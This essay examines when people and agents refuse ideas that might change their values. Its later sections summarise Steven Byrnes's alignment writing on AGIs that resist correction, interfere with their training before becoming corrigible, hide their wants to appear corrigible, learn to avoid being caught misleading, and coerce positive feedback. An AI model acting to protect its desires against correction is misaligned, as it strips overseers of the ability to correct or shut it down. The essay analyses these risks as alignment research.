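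If Gendler is right, imaginative resistance works somewhat like a filter on thoughts. Such resistance makes sense if imagined attitudes carry over into real life. In experiments, people's liking for a friend carried over to a café where they had imagined meeting that friend. But these experiments did not test moral attitudes, and a reader can usually imagine a murderer's point of view without accepting it.

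In *Rationality and the Unthinkable* (1988), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "unthinkable" slightly differently, for acts that people cannot bring themselves to do even if they have decided that the act would be best. He argues that these limits are part of who a person is, and that someone willing to do anything at all would have no firm character.

A person may be able to think about an act that is unthinkable in Frankfurt's sense, meaning one they can't bring themselves to do. Gandhi could imagine a murder in detail and still be unable to commit one. An agent with limits like this could safely consider many dangerous ideas, as long as considering them didn't gradually weaken the limits. The limits can also be mistaken, as when someone can't bring themselves to report a violent brother to the police.

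Tetlock and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz for an argument that doesn't depend on how a thought affects the thinker. Being someone's friend partly means treating the friendship as having no price, so a person who seriously considers selling it has already failed as a friend, whatever they decide. This is a good reason not to consider an offer for the friendship, but it doesn't rule out studying the subject. An economist can investigate how much money people would accept to move away from their friends without putting a price on her own friendships.

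### The case for refusing

An agent can judge a possible change only by the values it has now. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a man leading a disarmament project because he desperately wants to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. Even if he sees nothing wrong with bliss, he refuses because he would lose his motivation and the project would suffer.

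Some changes also make it harder to recognise or correct a mistake. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. If he tried smoking and regretted it, cigarettes would already have changed the value function he would use to decide whether to quit. By contrast, someone who orders a bad meal can easily decide not to order it again.

These arguments would rule out too much if they applied to every change. People travel, go to university and have children knowing that doing so may change their priorities. Byrnes thinks agents will protect their desires by default, especially desires about the distant future, but that other desires can lead them to accept or even seek change. For example, a person who wants to be virtuous might welcome a change that seemed likely to make them kinder.

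The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change what people care about and also teach them something they could not have learned in any other way. One of her main examples is having a first child. People who have never been parents can't learn how much they would value parenthood by imagining it, so they can't compare life with and without a child in the usual way. Paul suggests that they can still choose based on whether they want to find out what the new life is like.

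If she is right, someone who refuses such an experience because they expect to dislike the result may be claiming to know too much, as may someone who accepts because they expect to enjoy it. Her argument gives Gandhi no reason to take the murder pill, because he objects to the deaths it would cause and doesn't need to know what it would feel like to want them.

### The case against refusing

An agent that refuses every idea that might change its values will also keep its mistaken values. A reader of Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) illustrates this with someone who values the moon but thinks it is a white paper circle taped to the ceiling. A friend points out that the real moon is a huge rock in space. The news is unwelcome because a rock that far away is much harder to protect than a piece of paper. The person also judges the news while still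 valuing the paper as the moon, so they have a reason to ignore it.

The reader thinks people do something similar when they say they value peace and harmony but avoid every difficult conversation. Their disagreements get worse, and if someone points this out, they see the criticism as another threat to harmony. Byrnes agreed that people and AGIs can both fail in this way.

New ideas have also helped people recognise wrongs they had previously accepted. Another reader of Byrnes argues that compassion for strangers depends heavily on culture and philosophical reasoning, as well as innate drives. As evidence, the reader says that almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, even among people who saw slaves suffering every day. This is an exaggeration, since slaves certainly objected. Still, if a slave owner had protected his values by refusing to consider arguments against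 slavery, the people he enslaved would have suffered for it.

Whether an agent should refuse to consider an idea depends heavily on whether it admits that it might be wrong. In the earlier calculation, the agent avoided an idea worth 5 that had a 10% chance of changing its values, because it counted every change as a loss of 100. Suppose instead that it counts changes for the worse as a loss of 100 and corrections as a gain of 100. If a quarter of the possible changes would be corrections, the expected loss is 10% × (75 − 25), or 5, which cancels the value of the idea. If more than a quarter would be corrections, the agent should consider the idea.

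These numbers are invented. Also, only an agent that already wants better values would count a correction as a gain. Many people want better values, but an AI that wanted only paperclips would not.

Refusal also prevents people from checking whether their values support what they are about to do. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman describes Paul Jennings Hill, who killed a doctor and the doctor's bodyguard because he believed that abortion was murder. In his last words before his execution, Hill urged people who shared his belief to do what they had to do to stop abortion. His case shows how much harm a person can do while remaining faithful to a value, though it can't show that he would have acted differently if he had listened to other arguments.

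Other people can exploit a person's willingness to refuse ideas by deciding which ones are forbidden. In *The boundaries of the thinkable*, Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008) discuss how political communities set such limits. One of their examples is whether a good environmentalist can support nuclear energy or permits to pollute. Members who question a community's sacred values may look stupid or ill-intentioned, and the others may shun them.

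People may even punish someone for failing to condemn a forbidden idea. In the experiment on forbidden purchases, students who felt more outrage tended to judge a student politician more harshly for refusing to oppose funding for a campus group. The group had merely invited a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights. This kind of pressure gives people a reason to avoid an idea whether or not the idea is true or dangerous. A dishonest leader could use this pressure to keep followers from hearing the evidence against him.

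### Telling learning from corruption

One possible way to tell good changes in values from bad ones is to see whether they survive hearing the other side. For example, someone who joined a political movement after reading only its pamphlets could then read its critics. If their enthusiasm quickly disappears, the pamphlets probably left out something important.

This test works poorly for changes that do not depend on arguments. A smoker can hear about lung cancer every day and still want a cigarette. The test also assumes that the person can listen fairly. If the movement has taught its members that all critics are liars, they may keep their beliefs no matter how much criticism they hear.

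The reader who described the paper moon suggests looking at how a change in values happens. In their experience, people resist such changes mainly because they distrust the process, and will accept surprisingly large ones once they see that the process serves what they care about. So we could ask whether a person would still accept a change if they understood how it happened. Someone who learned they liked a café only because they had imagined a friend there might decide to discount the feeling.

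A person can understand exactly how nicotine causes addiction and still become addicted. A skilled manipulator will try to win people's trust before changing anything else about them, so their approval of how they are being changed may itself be a result of the manipulation.

Parents often use a different test: they ask whether the child will later be glad. The same reader lets their daughter eat whatever she wants on Sundays, even when her choices seem unwise, but would stop her from playing in a busy street. They expect her to approve of both decisions when she grows up. This test works because the parent expects the adult to be wiser than the child. It fails when the change corrupts the person who will later judge it. After taking a pill that makes him want to murder people, Gandhi might be happy with his new desires. Byrnes similarly notes that people who say they have grown older and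 wiser may only be rationalising a change they could not have prevented.

We could also check whether a new value disappears when the reason for it turns out to be false. If someone stops trusting a colleague because of a rumour, and still distrusts him after learning that the rumour was false, something has probably gone wrong. But this test would also count some good changes as corruption, such as the concern for the poor that a former Christian keeps after losing their faith.

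No single test works for every kind of change, but using several may reveal problems that one would miss. The best reason to refuse an experience in advance is that it may prevent a person from using any of these tests. Addiction can do this, and so can joining a group that cuts members off from their friends. A book rarely does, because a reader can put it down, discuss it with other people and read replies to it.

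### When it pays not to know

People also avoid information for reasons other than protecting their values. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. They argue that it can help people manage their emotions, preserve a pleasant surprise, gain an advantage in negotiations or make fair decisions.

An orchestra may ask musicians to audition behind a screen so the judges can't see them. This works well because the judges know in advance which information could bias them, and they know it has nothing to do with how well someone plays. They can also find out who the musicians are after making their decision. Someone who refuses to hear any criticism of their religion has none of these advantages.

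People can also know something and choose not to use it. In another of Tetlock and colleagues' experiments, participants set insurance prices for neighbourhoods with different levels of risk, then learned that the riskier neighbourhoods had more black residents. Of the 52 liberals, 27 lowered their prices, compared with 2 of the 48 conservatives. In a related experiment, liberals were especially likely to say that using such statistics would be wrong even if they were accurate, but no more likely than others to dispute them.

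People who refuse in this way can still learn about the subject. They can keep investigating why some neighbourhoods are riskier while refusing to charge the residents more. If only the experience of something is likely to change a person's values, they can study it without experiencing it. Byrnes, for example, can learn everything that scientists know about cigarettes without smoking one.

### An AGI that avoids being changed

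Byrnes calls his own avoidance of cigarettes "deliberate incomplete exploration", and he expects that an AGI could likewise avoid situations that it expected to change its desires. It might also have methods that people lack, such as lowering its own learning rate, or adding a button that let it inspect each change to its desires and reverse the ones it disliked.

An AGI might refuse to consider an idea because thinking about it could change what the AGI wants. This is good for the designers if the AGI already wants to help people, because refusing can protect that desire from corruption. But an AGI that has acquired a desire its designers dislike would have the same reason to refuse, and it could use the same methods to avoid correction.

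The desires an AGI ends up with could also depend on chance. If it began protecting its desires, it would keep the ones it already had, and these might depend on its training environment, the order of its experiences or the random numbers used to start its training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with others, but it makes the AGI's eventual desires harder to predict.

A brain-like AGI's value function starts out random, so its values have to change a lot before they are worth protecting. This means designers can't avoid the problem by protecting its values from the beginning. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes therefore describes a handoff between two reasons for expecting the AGI to be safe.

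Early in training, the AGI does not want to accept correction, but it is too incompetent to interfere with its learning. Its designers hope that by the time it can interfere, it will be corrigible, meaning that it wants people to remain in control and able to correct it or turn it off. It would then understand how its goals are changing and approve, so it would let the process continue.

The danger is that the AGI will become able to interfere with its training before it approves of that training. It would then have a reason to block the rest, including the part that might have made it corrigible. Byrnes leaves out a third option, making interference impossible even for a highly intelligent AGI, because he doesn't think it's realistic.

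The designers might not notice that the handoff had failed. Today, when programmers dislike what an AI does, they can turn it off, change its rewards or its training, and try again. But an AGI that was good at planning could anticipate this and hide what it wanted. It might then behave just like an AGI that sincerely accepted correction.

A corrigible AGI would not have to accept every influence on its values. Byrnes allows that it might interfere with its learning in ways that people would approve of. For example, it might refuse to read messages from someone trying to turn it against its owners. But it would not use such refusals to prevent its designers from correcting it.

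### Too much learning and too little

Designers might try to stop an AGI's values from changing once it wants the right things. Byrnes thinks this may be possible because learning facts and learning desires are separate processes. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes his world-model but not his desires, whereas he gains a new desire when he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant. An AGI needs to keep learning facts to be useful, but its designers could pause or limit the learning that changes its desires.

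Byrnes uses the term "over-sculpting" for what happens when this learning goes on too long. The AGI's desires match its reward function more and more closely, including any mistakes in it. For example, an AGI that is rewarded when people give it positive feedback might learn to want the feedback itself and force people to give it by kidnapping their families.

If the designers stop the learning too early, the AGI may keep desires they never intended. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting. There may also be no good time to stop. He expects an AGI to learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people visibly react when they catch someone misleading them.

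Byrnes thinks the brain deals with this problem by pausing some of its learning in certain situations. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet full of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out. He would refuse, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would immediately feel bad.

On Byrnes's account, the learned predictor behind compassion learns only when real people are present. When they are absent, it stops learning but still responds to thoughts about them, so people don't gradually lose their compassion for absent friends. Byrnes calls this explanation oversimplified. If it is right, thinking can produce rewards and change the value function, but it can't retrain this part of the reward system.

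Pausing can also preserve mistakes, such as a self-confirming fear. Byrnes thinks someone could meet thousands of harmless garden spiders and still be afraid of them.

### Choosing a concept for an AGI to value

Byrnes's 2023 plan relies on one large change to an AGI's values. The designers would wait until the AGI was thinking about a chosen concept, such as human flourishing, and identify the activity in its world-model that represented the concept. They would set the concept's valence very high, then turn off the learning that changes desires, or at least prevent this desire from fading and any other from becoming as strong.

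This is an extreme form of under-sculpting. The designers would have to identify the right concept, because the AGI might be thinking about a person in a video saying the words "human flourishing" rather than about human flourishing itself. Byrnes writes in the opening of *Plan for mediocre alignment* that he does not know whether the plan would lead to a good future.

If it worked, he would expect the AGI to protect its new value from self-deception. Someone who loved the moon and heard that a villain planned to blow it up would not try to convince themselves that a paper circle was the moon. Judging by their present values, they would see that this would not save the moon. The reader who gave the paper-moon example replied that people fail at this all the time, because they often do not clearly understand what they value. An AGI with a poor understanding of human flourishing might therefore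 protect the wrong thing.

Even if the AGI understood the concept of human flourishing well at first, the concept would change as it learned more. Byrnes compares the plan to building on shifting sand. Suppose the AGI considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon their faith. This might fit some of its associations with human flourishing, such as happiness, but conflict with others, such as respect for people's choices.

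A person could think about the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. A brain-like AGI without human social instincts would not have these reactions. Byrnes thinks it might form a preference almost at random, or replace its confused concept with new ones that had no valence and become indifferent to people. So even if an AGI refused every attempt to change its desires, learning about the world could still change what it was trying to achieve.

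Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. He thinks people underestimate the problem because "human flourishing" partly means "whatever is good for people". When they ask whether something unfamiliar counts as flourishing, they use their own moral reactions to decide whether it seems good.

A reader disagreed, pointing out that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral situations using intuitions from their training. Byrnes anticipates a similar objection in his post. He replies that even strange science-fiction scenarios are familiar to language models, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. He expects the future to include situations as foreign to us as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. We don't yet know how good any AI's moral judgement would be in those situations.
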